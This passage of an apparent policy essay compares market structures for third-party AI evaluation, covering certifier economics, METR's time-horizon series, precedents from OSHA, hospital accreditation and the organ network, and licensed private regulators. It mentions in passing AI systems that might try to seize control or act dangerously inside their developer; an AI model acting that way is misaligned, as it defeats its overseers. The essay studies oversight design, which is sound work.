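Strausz assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate. Buyers of beef or accounting services may eventually do so, but a finding that an AI system would not try to seize control might go untested for years. If the chance of discovery were 30%, the sole certifier in the table would gain 15 from a bribe against an expected loss of 12, so monopoly would not keep it honest. Strausz acknowledges that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory.

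The producer in the model also knows the quality of its product, and one inspection reveals it perfectly, so a second inspection adds nothing. AI developers, however, often don't know what they have built. For example, METR reported that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain how to interpret the evidence about faster AI research. A second evaluator with different methods could discover something that neither the developer nor the first evaluator knew. This also affects the cost comparison, because subadditivity compares the cost of producing the *same* output, and two independent opinions are a more valuable output than one opinion delivered twice.

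Strausz's certifier earns its income from fees, as Accenture's evaluation business will, but METR refuses them. Future donations might keep an evaluator honest, as future profit does for Strausz's certifier, if donors abandoned an evaluator that had misled the public. Dependence on the developer for access has the opposite effect, since an evaluator can lose that access, and its future work, by being honest. A sole evaluator could resist that pressure if the law required developers to use it, but under the voluntary agreements of 2026 a developer could go without third-party evaluation.

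Strausz does help explain why developers would want an outside evaluator. A producer that vouches for itself risks only its own future sales, whereas a certifier risks the business of every producer it serves. If inspection is free and bribes keep their full value, Strausz's formulas give the outside certifier the advantage once there are three producers. There are more than three leading AI developers, but not many more, so an AI evaluator can accumulate far less business than a laboratory that tests thousands of consumer products.

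### Sharing the suite

The $20 million suite in the cost example is mostly information, which costs little to copy. If its owner licenses it to a rival, the twelve evaluations again cost $32 million in total, made up of $20 million for one suite and $12 million for the work. The total is the same whether each firm does six evaluations or one does nine and the other three. The duplicated cost came from building a second suite, and competition between firms that share a suite adds nothing to it.

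Joskow describes regulators doing much the same with electricity and telephones, keeping the network as a regulated monopoly and letting rival firms compete to supply services over it. But an evaluator that owns the suite and also sells evaluations could charge rivals too much for a licence or give them the newest tasks late. A regulator or funder would have to set the terms of access, unless a public body owned the suite.

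Competitors may also keep their methods to themselves. A commenter on *Would more model evals teams be good?* worried that an evaluator would lose its lead by sharing techniques, while secrecy would make everyone's evaluations weaker. The commenter was not very confident of this, because AI companies publish a lot of research despite competing fiercely.

Licensing doesn't give a rival a secure facility, cleared staff or a contract with the developer, and it gives more people access to dangerous tests. The owner could avoid the last problem by running the hazardous tests in its own facility and giving other evaluators the results to interpret.

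### Competing for the monopoly

Even where having a single provider is cheapest, it need not be the same provider forever. In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz distinguished competition within a market from competition for the right to serve it. A government could invite bids, give the winner an exclusive contract and invite bids again when the contract expired. Joskow notes that this requires several bidders who don't collude, and that it suits services such as rubbish collection and ambulances. Their equipment can be moved from one town to another, and it is fairly easy to specify in a contract what the customer should get.

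Oliver Williamson, another economist, objected that many natural monopolies are very different from this. They need expensive assets that last for decades, the incumbent knows more than its challengers, and technology changes faster than the people writing contracts can anticipate. American cities tried franchises for gas, electricity and telephones, but many of the contracts broke down as conditions changed, and state commissions eventually took over. Cable television franchises seem to have fared better.

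AI evaluation falls somewhere between rubbish collection and a gas network in how well it suits competitive bidding for a contract. Test suites go out of date quickly, so an incumbent that lost the contract would not leave behind decades of investment. But a contract might specify tests that are useless within months, and an incumbent that had worked inside a developer would know things no challenger could. The contract could reduce this advantage by requiring a losing incumbent to sell its tasks and human comparison data to the winner at a price fixed in advance.

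A tender also conflicts with Strausz's argument for monopoly, because Demsetz wanted bidding to remove excess profit and Strausz relies on that profit to keep the certifier honest. Even if the contract is generous, the certifier has less future profit to lose as the end approaches. Take the earlier market, with a profit of 10 a year, and suppose the winner has five years and no hope of renewal. In the first year, its profit from later years is worth 23.6, which is more than the bribe of 15. By the third year it is worth only 14.4, so the certifier gains more by taking the bribe. A government would have to fix the fee, choose between bidders on quality, and make renewal depend on past accuracy.

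### What a monopolist might do

An honest monopolist could still disclose very little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality meets a minimum standard, and that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure.

Strausz's market shows why. If inspection is free and the certifier announces exact quality, it can earn at most ⅛ per producer on average, because only the better half will buy a certificate. Suppose it instead announces only that a product has passed a very low standard, which tells buyers almost nothing. Buyers will pay the average, ½, for anything that passes and almost nothing for anything else. Nearly every producer will then pay close to ½ for a certificate, so the certifier earns about four times as much.

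Real certifiers do give coarse results. *Coarse Grades* reports that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests the safety of electrical and other products, issues pass/fail labels and typically keeps the exact results confidential. This doesn't show that market power causes the coarseness, and the profit motive in Lizzeri's model doesn't apply to METR, whose reports contain far more than a pass or fail. Developers impose most of the secrecy in METR's case, but a commercial evaluator with exclusive standing would have a reason to keep more secret than developers require.

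A monopolist might also do worse work. Barnett argues in *Intermediaries revisited* that a dominant certifier will let quality slip until its users are almost ready to switch. Quality can fall a long way before then, because switching is costly and a newcomer takes years to earn a reputation. Barnett sees nonprofit and partnership structures as a partial remedy, since they limit what managers and owners can gain by cutting corners. But Barnett warns that making entry easier can weaken a certifier's incentive to be accurate, which is close to Strausz's point. Only evidence can settle whether competition has made certifiers more lenient in practice, as critics of credit rating agencies allege.

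### Which parts of evaluation could be a natural monopoly

The best candidates for a natural monopoly are collections of hazardous biological and cyber-attack tests and the secure facilities for running them. They are expensive to duplicate, a leak could do real harm, and several evaluators could use the results from one facility. Human attempts at month-long tasks may also be a candidate, mainly because so few qualified people will take a month off to do them, and less because of the $8,000 cost. Two evaluators competing for the same few experts would drive up the price for both.

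Access to a developer is a harder case because each additional team inside the company means another contract, another security review and more staff time. The developer therefore has good reason to keep the number of teams small. But this work grows roughly in proportion to the number of teams, and a second team may notice what the first missed. The added work is a reason to have two or three embedded evaluators rather than twenty, but not to have only one.

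The argument barely applies to tests of released models, which any competent group can run with a modest test suite and paid access. It also does not apply to interpreting results or investigating incidents, where most of the cost is skilled people's time. A second team investigating at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack would have needed another six days on site, but it could have read the 70,000 messages and files that were already there.

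## The argument that the first evaluator should keep special standing

A developer with room for two or three embedded evaluators has to choose which organisations to use, as does a government that wants a single secure facility for hazardous tests. Cost and security help determine the number of places, but not who should fill them. One simple rule is historical priority, which means keeping whoever was there first. For tests of how well AI agents work on their own, that would probably be METR.

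### Four reasons to favour whoever came first

The most intuitive reason for special standing is to reward METR's early work. METR wrote tasks and paid people to attempt them when few others were doing so, and a latecomer can now copy the method for much less. On this argument, METR would deserve a reward even if a rival's tests were now better. The other reasons concern METR's usefulness. It can offer an unbroken series of measurements, it has gained knowledge and trust through its access to developers, and many people already use its scale. These reasons would no longer hold if a rival became more useful.

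Someone who builds a good test deserves credit for it, and perhaps a fee when others use it, but it is hard to argue from this that everyone else should be barred from testing. Barring them would also deprive outsiders of a second opinion. METR would have to share whatever it has earned, since outside programmers wrote some of its tasks, donors paid for them, and developers gave it free use of their models.

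A better version of the argument is that perhaps nobody will build the next expensive test suite without hope of a reward, which is roughly why governments grant patents. But a patent only stops rivals from copying an invention for a limited time, and leaves them free to invent something else. Similarly, METR could charge for its tasks or keep them private, but it would have no power over an evaluator that wrote its own. METR also built its suite mainly on donations and with no prospect of an exclusive right, so at least one evaluator did not need that incentive.

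Knowledge gained through access is a stronger reason for special standing. People with less experience of developers' records might have missed the gaps that the Hugging Face investigators found in OpenAI's data. Trust is a more complicated reason, because an evaluator needs developers to trust it with secrets and the public to trust it to report bad news. Developers' trust probably grows with each visit, but close ties to them can weaken the public's. Developers also decide who gets access, so a rule that rewarded past access would let them choose their own permanent evaluator.

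People who compare AI models benefit from a shared scale, but that doesn't require giving one evaluator special standing. Several evaluators can use the same scale, just as several railway companies can use the same track gauge.

### How an early lead can become permanent

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows that when technologies improve as more people adopt them (increasing returns), the market can settle on one that is not the most efficient. According to *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), this can happen even if every individual choice is perfectly rational. Evaluators plausibly have increasing returns too, because each evaluation teaches the staff something and adds an earlier result to compare with the next one. This is a reason to discount one argument METR's supporters could make,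 that developers and officials keep choosing it.

In a made-up example, evaluator A starts out better than evaluator B, but B learns faster. The table shows how much each evaluator's next evaluation is worth to a developer, depending on how many that evaluator has already done.

| Evaluations already done | Value of A's next one | Value of B's next one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 | 11 | 11 |
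| 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 5 | 15 | 23 |
| 9 | 19 | 35 |

The first developer compares 10 with 8 and hires A. The next one compares 11 with 8, because B still has no experience, and also hires A. So does every developer after that. Ten evaluations from A are worth 145 in total, while ten from B would have been worth 215. No developer made a mistake, but B never gained the experience it needed to improve.

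Luck can also decide which evaluator prevails when neither is better. Suppose that each evaluation adds 1 point to the value of that evaluator's next one, and that developers arrive in random order. Half of them prefer A by 4 points, for reasons of their own, and half prefer B by 4. Once A has done five more evaluations than B, even the developers who prefer B will hire A, and B will get no more work. If A and B start level, each has an even chance of reaching that lead first. If A had already done three evaluations before B opened, A's chance would be 80%, solely because it opened earlier.

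Arthur also found that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily reverse lock-in. In the table, a subsidy of just over 2 would have persuaded the first developer to try B, but after ten evaluations by A, the subsidy would have to exceed 12. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, because developers who expect everyone to end up with A have a reason to start with A. American developers were in roughly this position in 2026, choosing evaluators while waiting to see whom the government would recognise.

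None of this proves that METR's lead is harmful. According to an essay on path dependence at FindLaw, lock-in matters to economists only when it excludes something better, since people are always locked in to some things. Nobody has identified a better evaluator that METR's lead has kept out. The example also leaves out that test suites become less useful over time. But Arthur's work does undermine the inference from popularity to quality, because if evaluation has increasing returns, METR would probably be the leading choice whether or not it was the best.

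### METR's time-horizon series

METR's time-horizon chart, its best-known product, is the best example of a series that people would not want to interrupt. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It also found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024.

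To calculate a horizon, METR first times people on each task and then has the model attempt the same tasks repeatedly. It fits a curve to the results, which in its standard form is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) quotes METR's figures of about 55 minutes at a 50% success rate and 20 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 1.4, which gives a horizon of only about 6 minutes at a 95% success rate.

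The method is attractive because it puts very different tasks on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an outside analysis, describes human time as a "common currency" and argues that the clear trend suggests METR is measuring something real.

Continuity matters because the trend is more informative than any single figure. Suppose METR's method always gave horizons 30% too long. Every figure would be wrong, but the doubling time would still be right, because the same error would affect every point. If instead an accurate evaluator produced the early points and one with the 30% error produced the later ones, the switch would look like extra progress. With a true doubling time of seven months, it would add more than two and a half months of progress that never happened. For tracking the trend, a mediocre evaluator that never changes its methods can therefore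 be more useful than two good ones whose scales differ.

METR, however, has had to change its own suite as models outgrew it. At least 58 of the 228 tasks in the January 2026 version were not in the earlier one. Even people who only quote METR therefore need to say which version they mean, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* does when it attributes its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to "time-horizon-1.0". *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which uses the 228 tasks, gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes. It would be unsafe to measure the progress of OpenAI's models by dividing o3's 110 minutes by that 4, because the 110 comes from the earlier suite. The fact that METR produced both suites doesn't by itself put their results on the same scale.

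### Whether the series needs METR

METR can connect an old suite to a new one by running some of the same models on both. If horizons are consistently 20% longer on the new suite, METR can adjust for the difference. Statistical offices do something similar when they replace the goods in a price index. A rival could also connect its suite to METR's by testing models that METR has already published results for. Some old models will no longer be available, but METR has the same problem whenever it writes new tasks.

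Parts of the series are already independent of METR, because other people could still interpret its published results if it stopped work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* reproduced the chart from METR's public data, then criticised it and fitted different models to the same results. It found that the time a task takes people predicts fairly well how difficult it is for AI systems, though the relationship has a noticeable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. It also argued that a plot of success at every task length is a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

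Adding a new model to the chart is harder. An outsider would need all the tasks, and METR keeps some private because publishing them would let developers train on them and ruin the test. The outsider would also need to run the model in a similar way and, if the model is unreleased, get the developer's permission. METR could deposit its private tasks, human times and scoring instructions with a trusted body, which would release them to a successor under the same secrecy rules. The series would then survive if METR closed or its funders decided that somebody else should run it.

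So continuity depends mainly on tasks, records and overlapping measurements. METR's staff have undocumented knowledge of these, which is a good reason to pay METR to help during a handover but a weaker reason to stop others from publishing time horizons.

An uninterrupted series can also preserve a mistake. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a computer could automatically score every task in the earlier suite, and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, works best on such tasks. If AI systems have improved faster on these tasks than on messier work, METR's chart could exaggerate general progress year after year. A second series built from different tasks might expose the problem.

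### Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, once gave established certifiers special legal status and later removed it.

Soon after its creation in 1970, OSHA began to require independent approval of certain workplace equipment. One early rule, which the trade magazine In Compliance quotes, accepted approval from any nationally recognised testing laboratory, "such as, but not limited to", Underwriters Laboratories (UL) and Factory Mutual. But OSHA never defined "nationally recognised" and had no working procedure for other laboratories to qualify. When OSHA eventually reviewed its rules, it found 23 provisions that named the two laboratories, and classed 13 of them as allowing only those two. For example, a fire extinguisher on a vehicle carrying explosives needed approval from one or the other.

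OSHA had written an accreditation procedure in 1973 but never put it into effect. Other laboratories said they were losing business, and MET, a small testing company in Baltimore, sued. In a 1983 settlement, OSHA agreed to keep working on a rule that would remove the names. It published a proposal in March 1984 and held hearings that autumn. It had still not finished more than two years later, and MET went back to court. In December 1987 a judge gave the agency 120 days to finish. The final rule appeared in the *Federal Register* on April 12, 1988, and took effect on June 13.

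The two favoured laboratories did not defend their special status. "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out," UL's representative told the hearing. Factory Mutual's representative said that many other laboratories were qualified. The one objection came from a contractors' association, which relied almost entirely on the argument from trust. It said that the existing laboratories had an excellent record and that a change could greatly confuse the public, which relied on familiar labels. OSHA replied that it was not criticising either laboratory and had seen no evidence that a change would confuse people.

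Under the new rule, a laboratory has to show that it can test the particular equipment, that it monitors factories and the use of its label, and that it is completely independent of the manufacturers, sellers and employers concerned. It also needs procedures for producing unbiased reports and handling complaints. OSHA inspects the applicant and invites public comment before it decides. Recognition lasts five years and covers specified products, so a laboratory could qualify only for safety cans. OSHA considered letting laboratories declare themselves qualified, but commenters feared that incompetent ones would do so and that employers couldn't tell them from competent ones.

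OSHA gave both incumbents temporary recognition for five years, so they could keep working without having to wait with other applicants. A gap in approvals would have left employers unable to comply with the rules. UL's temporary recognition ran until June 13, 1993, after which UL had to apply for renewal (OSHA 1995). OSHA renewed Factory Mutual's recognition in 1995 under the same rule that applied to its competitors.

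UL kept one advantage, its role in writing standards, which may be the most relevant part of this history for AI. Most of the standards that laboratories used for these tests were American national standards that UL had developed, and most of the others either belonged to Factory Mutual or were ones UL was still developing. One potential competitor told OSHA that it would test only to the national standards based on UL's work, because it wrote none itself. Laboratories could now compete to do the testing while using UL's standards. An AI evaluator could likewise run tasks that METR had written, if METR or a regulator agreed on terms.

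Competitors did arrive, and OSHA counts 21 recognised laboratories in *Definition and Requirements for a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (29 CFR 1910.7)* (2024). About three organisations apply each year, and OSHA usually turns away two of them before any inspection.

The effect on workers is unknown. When OSHA considered a European proposal to let manufacturers declare their own electrical products safe, it looked for statistics on whether outside approval improved safety. OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) reports that commenters agreed no such data existed in the United States or Europe. Without data comparing the safety of approved and unapproved equipment, nobody could have told whether it mattered which laboratory gave the approval. OSHA added that it had received no evidence against its original finding that the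 1988 programme would not reduce safety, but this is weak support for the finding because so little had been measured.

### The Joint Commission

Hospital accreditation has better data. The 1965 law that created Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, named the Joint Commission. Hospitals must meet certain conditions before Medicare will pay them, and any hospital accredited by the Joint Commission automatically counted as meeting them. Officials call this power "deeming authority".

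The Joint Commission never had a complete monopoly, because hospitals could also use an osteopathic accreditor or ask for a state inspection. Its privilege was secure authority, which MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight* describes as automatic and not subject to oversight by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare. CMS could not simply decline to renew the Joint Commission's approval if it thought the commission was doing a poor job.

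The challenge came from Congress. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS approves Joint Commission's hospital deeming authority* describes years of earlier criticism of the Joint Commission's ability to detect serious deficiencies. CMS traces the change to section 125 of a Medicare act of July 2008. Congress overrode President Bush's veto of the act on July 15, according to AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority*. Hospital accreditation was only one provision of the act, so Congress was not voting mainly on the Joint Commission.

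The law gave the Joint Commission 24 months to apply for the deeming authority it had held by right, and hospitals it had accredited kept their status in the meantime. Any accreditor that wants the same authority must assure CMS that its requirements are at least as strict as Medicare's. CMS now makes every accreditor, including the Joint Commission, reapply at least every six years. CMS granted deeming authority to Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a newer competitor, in September 2008 and approved the Joint Commission's application the following year.

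The Joint Commission, the first hospital accreditor, has kept its lead since losing its legal privilege. Kayfes (2026), in *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, counted 3,781 hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation and 367 with DNV's, a ratio of about ten to one more than sixteen years after the market opened. This could be the lock-in Arthur described, or hospitals may simply prefer the Joint Commission's service.

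If hospitals were staying with a worse accreditor, their patients might have worse outcomes. Kayfes compared 946 large hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with 97 accredited by DNV, on 24 measures that included infections, deaths, readmissions and an overall star rating. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals every three years against its own standards, while DNV visits annually and also requires certification to ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Yet the two groups of hospitals showed no statistically significant difference on 23 of the 24 measures. The exception was the death rate among heart failure patients, which was 11.1% at Joint Commission hospitals and 11.7% at DNV hospitals.

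That exception may well be due to chance. If the accreditors were equally good and the 24 measures were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be about 71%. Hospitals also choose their accreditor, and Kayfes did not adjust for differences between those that chose the Joint Commission and those that chose DNV. The sample was large enough to detect small to moderate differences but could have missed very small ones. Earlier research summarised by Kayfes found no significant difference in 30-day deaths between hospitals with Joint Commission accreditation and those that relied on state review, and only modest differences in readmissions.

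Accreditation may well help patients even if the choice of accreditor makes little difference. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect of accreditation, five found none, and no study concluded that the overall effect was harmful. As for historical priority, patients at hospitals accredited by the newcomer did about as well as patients at those accredited by the incumbent, so there was no good safety reason to protect the incumbent. But they did no better either, so the result doesn't support the expectation that competition would raise standards.

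### The organ transplant network

The US organ transplant network is a less exact comparison, because the organisation that runs it does not certify anything. It maintains the national registry that matches donated organs with patients. If there were two competing registries, a patient on one might miss a suitable organ on the other. The network is therefore closer to evaluation infrastructure than to an evaluation service.

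The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) was the network's only contractor for decades. The Senate HELP Committee's summary of the reform bill calls this a monopoly held since 1984, the year of the act that established the network. The challenge came partly from the responsible agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). The Regulatory Review's *Organ Transplantation System Modernization* (2024) describes how HRSA asked Congress, around the time of a critical Senate hearing, to let it award separate contracts for the network's board, operations and computer systems. HRSA also wanted to separate the network's board of directors from the contractor's board.

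Congress agreed and passed the *Securing the U.S. Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Act* (2023), which became law on September 22, 2023. It lets the government make several awards to public or private bodies and requires the awards for running the network to be separate from the award for supporting its board. The act has no detailed entry test like OSHA's. The government chooses among applicants for each piece of work, so organisations compete for contracts rather than run rival registries. UNOS said it did not oppose the law and welcomed the bidding, according to Fierce Healthcare.

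A supporter of the bill told the House that competition would "hopefully lead to more organs being transplanted" (Congressional Record, 2023). But even a clear rise in transplants would be hard to attribute to competition, because the reform also removed a limit on the network's funding, and HRSA planned a new board and better technology at the same time. The only study the act ordered was a review of the network's past financing.

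The division of the work is the useful part for AI. A country might want only one store of hazardous biological tests, just as it wants only one organ registry. The organisation that built the store could keep running it while a second body decided which evaluators could use it and a third maintained the software. If the founder also controlled the board, it could keep competitors out even if no law named it the sole evaluator.

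### What being first can justify

In all of these cases, lawmakers or regulators eventually removed a privilege, so the cases can't show how often a privilege deserves to last. But removing a privilege need not destroy the incumbent. Factory Mutual renewed its recognition under the new rule, and the Joint Commission still dominates its market. An AI evaluator that is as good as its supporters believe should also be able to pass an entry test.

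A regulator can reasonably presume that the first evaluator is competent. METR has published its methods and results for years, and a regulator could accept that record as evidence of competence while requiring a newcomer to pass a practical test. The regulator should drop the presumption if outsiders find serious errors in METR's work, and should apply it only to the kinds of evaluation METR has done. A good record of testing AI on software tasks is little evidence that an evaluator can assess biological risk, just as a laboratory that can test safety cans may know nothing about cables.

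A transition period is also easy to defend, because a sudden change could leave models untested while new evaluators apply. OSHA allowed five years and Congress allowed the Joint Commission two. Two years suits AI better, though even that may be too long, since METR's enlarged suite of January 2026 was nearly saturated within months. Other evaluators can compensate whoever built the tests with credit and payment. For example, they could name METR when they use its tasks and pay for the private ones.

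Excluding other evaluators requires a further reason, such as the danger of making more copies of a hazardous test. That reason would apply equally to a sole evaluator that started last year. If safety or cost does require a sole evaluator, the government should choose it by competition, which METR's experience might well help it win, and repeat the competition later.

The timing of the entry rule also matters. Arthur's work suggests that an early lead gets harder to reverse as it grows, and OSHA's history shows how long a temporary preference can last when nobody is responsible for ending it. OSHA took fifteen years and two lawsuits to replace its unused accreditation procedure with one that worked. A law that gives METR or any other evaluator a head start should therefore set an end date for it and specify how others can qualify before then.

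## The argument for licensed evaluators that compete

A law that lets new evaluators qualify must also set the requirements for staying qualified. The most detailed proposal for licensed competition is the regulatory market. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed it for AI in December 2019. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such a market would oversee.

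### How a regulatory market works

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, argue that governments cannot invent oversight methods as fast as companies build AI. In 2017 Alphabet spent $16.5 billion on research and development, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. Investors would fund better oversight if they could profit from it, so their scheme uses the law to create paying customers for it.

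Their worked example is commercial drones that rely on image-recognition software. An attacker can change an image so slightly that a person notices nothing but the software misreads it. In one well-known demonstration, software took a panda for a gibbon. A regulatory market would deal with the problem in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks on drones in service, but doesn't prescribe a method.
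2. Organisations apply for licences as private regulators and show the government that their methods can achieve the outcome. The government licenses several.
3. The law requires every drone company to buy the services of one of them. The company chooses which, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets its own technical requirements. It might test each client's software against attacks that it keeps secret, and it can fine a client that breaks its rules.
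5. The government audits the results, and restricts, suspends or withdraws the licence of a private regulator that misses the target.

A private regulator does more than an evaluator because it also writes and enforces rules. Later proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) keep the testing and technical standards but leave most of the punishment to governments and courts.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), a revised version of the proposal, adds a political argument. Governments have been leaving the details of AI rules to private standards bodies, and the engineers on their committees mostly work for the companies that will use the standards. The public can't easily read these standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the 14 AI standards that ISO, one such body, had produced by the summer of 2022, and had to agree not to share them. Engineers can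 safely write boiler standards because everyone agrees that a boiler shouldn't explode, but what counts as unfair treatment by a hiring algorithm is a political question. In a regulatory market, an accountable government would answer it.

### The conditions for competition

Private regulators are meant to compete on price and method, but not on how far they achieve public goals, because the government holds all of them to the same outcomes and can remove any that fall short. This oversight should distinguish a regulatory market from one in which companies simply buy the easiest test.

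Hadfield and Clark attach several conditions to their proposal. The market must have enough business for several private regulators, each with several clients. The government may have to cap market shares so that no regulator becomes dominant. Companies must be able to switch regulators easily, and the regulators must be independent of their clients. The government must also be able and willing to withdraw a regulator's licence.

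Legal services in England and Wales show that a market can have several regulators without competition between them. Under a 2007 act, a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and Clark and Hadfield counted nine that could regulate individuals. But each is tied to a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, and a lawyer would need different training to qualify under another. The regulators therefore had little risk of losing members, and they carried on much as before.

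An AI developer wouldn't have to retrain to switch evaluators, but a new evaluator would have to learn how the company works and build up its own test history. In the drone example, Clark and Hadfield suggest making the old regulator hand over its test sets and results. That would make switching easier but would give more people access to secret tests.

Credit rating agencies show how hard it can be to withdraw official approval. The US had approved ten by the time Clark and Hadfield wrote, but Moody's and S&P dominated the market. So many financial rules relied on the agencies' ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval was hardly credible. An AI evaluator could become equally hard to remove if insurance contracts, government purchases and court defences all depended on its certificates.

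### Whether frontier developers are enough customers

Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could not support a competitive market. There are more than three leading developers, but the market would still be small. Suppose six developers each have to hire one evaluator, and three evaluators have two clients apiece. Each developer could then take away half of its evaluator's frontier business by leaving, which gives it a great deal of influence over that evaluator.

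A cap on market share could make matters worse. If no evaluator may serve more than a third of the market, all three evaluators are already at the limit. A dissatisfied developer can't switch unless another developer moves the opposite way or a fourth evaluator opens. In this example, the cap prevents dominance but also limits switching, which is another of Hadfield and Clark's conditions.

Licensing evaluators would also save government little work. Hadfield and Clark imagine government supervising five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 companies. In frontier AI, it would supervise three evaluators instead of six developers, and would probably still need its own experts to judge the evaluators' work.

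The market could grow if several countries accepted the same evaluators. Medical devices have such a scheme, in which a manufacturer hires one private auditor and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US accept the report. The number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 by August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations serving them. But that scheme started with thousands of potential clients. International recognition would spare AI developers repeated evaluations, but it would not create many more frontier developers.

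Companies that use AI are a more promising source of work. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* puts business spending on AI at $37 billion in 2025 and describes firms that test AI insurance agents, driving assistants and other products. An evaluator could earn most of its income from such work and only a small share from frontier developers, so no single developer could threaten its survival. It would still need specialists for the frontier work, because someone who can tell whether an insurance agent rejects valid claims may not know how to test whether a model would help build a biological weapon.

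Donations could also support evaluators. Hadfield and Clark expect that licensing would lead some nonprofit research groups to raise much more from philanthropists, and other groups to become companies. METR, for example, has raised $71 million without charging developers. But if donations kept evaluators running, donors would decide how many survive, and the supposed discipline of the market would be weaker.

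### Ball's voluntary version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would reward developers for accepting oversight instead of requiring them to buy it. A developer could choose to have a licensed private body certify it and audit it once a year. In return, people harmed when a customer misused its model could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence by the developer, or harm from its own use of its models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. He later joined OpenAI, which could benefit from the protection (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

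Ball considers it essential to license more than one private body. Competition should curb the tendency of rules to become more complex and expensive. Different bodies could also try different ways of using AI to write tests and monitor companies, and some could specialise in robotics or in models that anyone can download. The scheme would also compete with the courts, since a developer that found certification too burdensome could decline it and accept the risk of lawsuits.

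Ball's proposal discourages developers from choosing the most lenient certifier by making their legal protection depend on the certifier keeping its licence. If companies A and B both use a lax certifier and B's model causes a major harm, the government can revoke the certifier's licence, and both companies then lose their protection. A therefore has a reason to avoid a careless certifier even if A's own models are safe.

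Ball calls revoking a licence a blunt instrument, and it would be especially blunt in a small market. Revoking one of three licences could expose a third of the leading developers to lawsuits at once, including some that had done nothing wrong. Every client would lobby against it, and officials might well give way. Clark and Hadfield's lesser penalties would be easier to use. For example, the government could bar a certifier from taking new clients while its existing clients found a replacement.

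In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht sees the opposite danger, that government could end up choosing which private bodies exist. Leicht also objects that the reward works only while developers fear lawsuits. Lawmakers who relied on the scheme would therefore have a reason to leave an unreasonable liability system alone.

Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, doubts that IVOs would reduce the state's role. They need licences, access to confidential systems and legal power to demand information, so somebody has to build an enforcement apparatus around them. They also need legal categories precise enough to audit against. Stout would rather set clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and perhaps monitor who gets access to the most dangerous capabilities. That could help against criminals who use AI, but it would do less about a model that acts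 dangerously inside the company that built it.

### Fathom's case for IVOs

Fathom campaigns for laws based on these ideas, so its publications are advocacy as well as analysis. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation and backed an unsuccessful California bill. Hadfield works with Fathom, and in August Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman argued for a federal IVO bill in Fortune (2026). A January report in Fortune (2026) lists Fathom among the funders of Miles Brundage's auditing institute. Support for licensed competition therefore comes from a fairly small and connected group. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations.

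Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* bases its case on separating three jobs. The developer builds the model, the government decides what counts as safe enough, and an IVO tests whether the model meets that standard. The IVO would use its own tools instead of checking the developer's paperwork. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposals for letting developers hire their own auditors and having government set only the audit method. A developer could then follow an approved method perfectly without anyone having decided how much risk was acceptable.

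Fathom is less committed to having several evaluators than its talk of a competitive marketplace suggests. It lists "a single IVO or a competitive marketplace" among the questions that remain open. It wants oversight to be mandatory for catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and it thinks a marketplace fits the voluntary part better. This is a large concession from the idea's main campaigner, because METR, SecureBio and their rivals mostly study catastrophic risks.

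The concession makes sense because only a few frontier developers build models that could cause a catastrophe, and the public can't avoid the consequences by buying from somebody else. By contrast, thousands of companies might want a certificate for a medical or financial product, and their customers could choose between competing seals.

### What several evaluators could add

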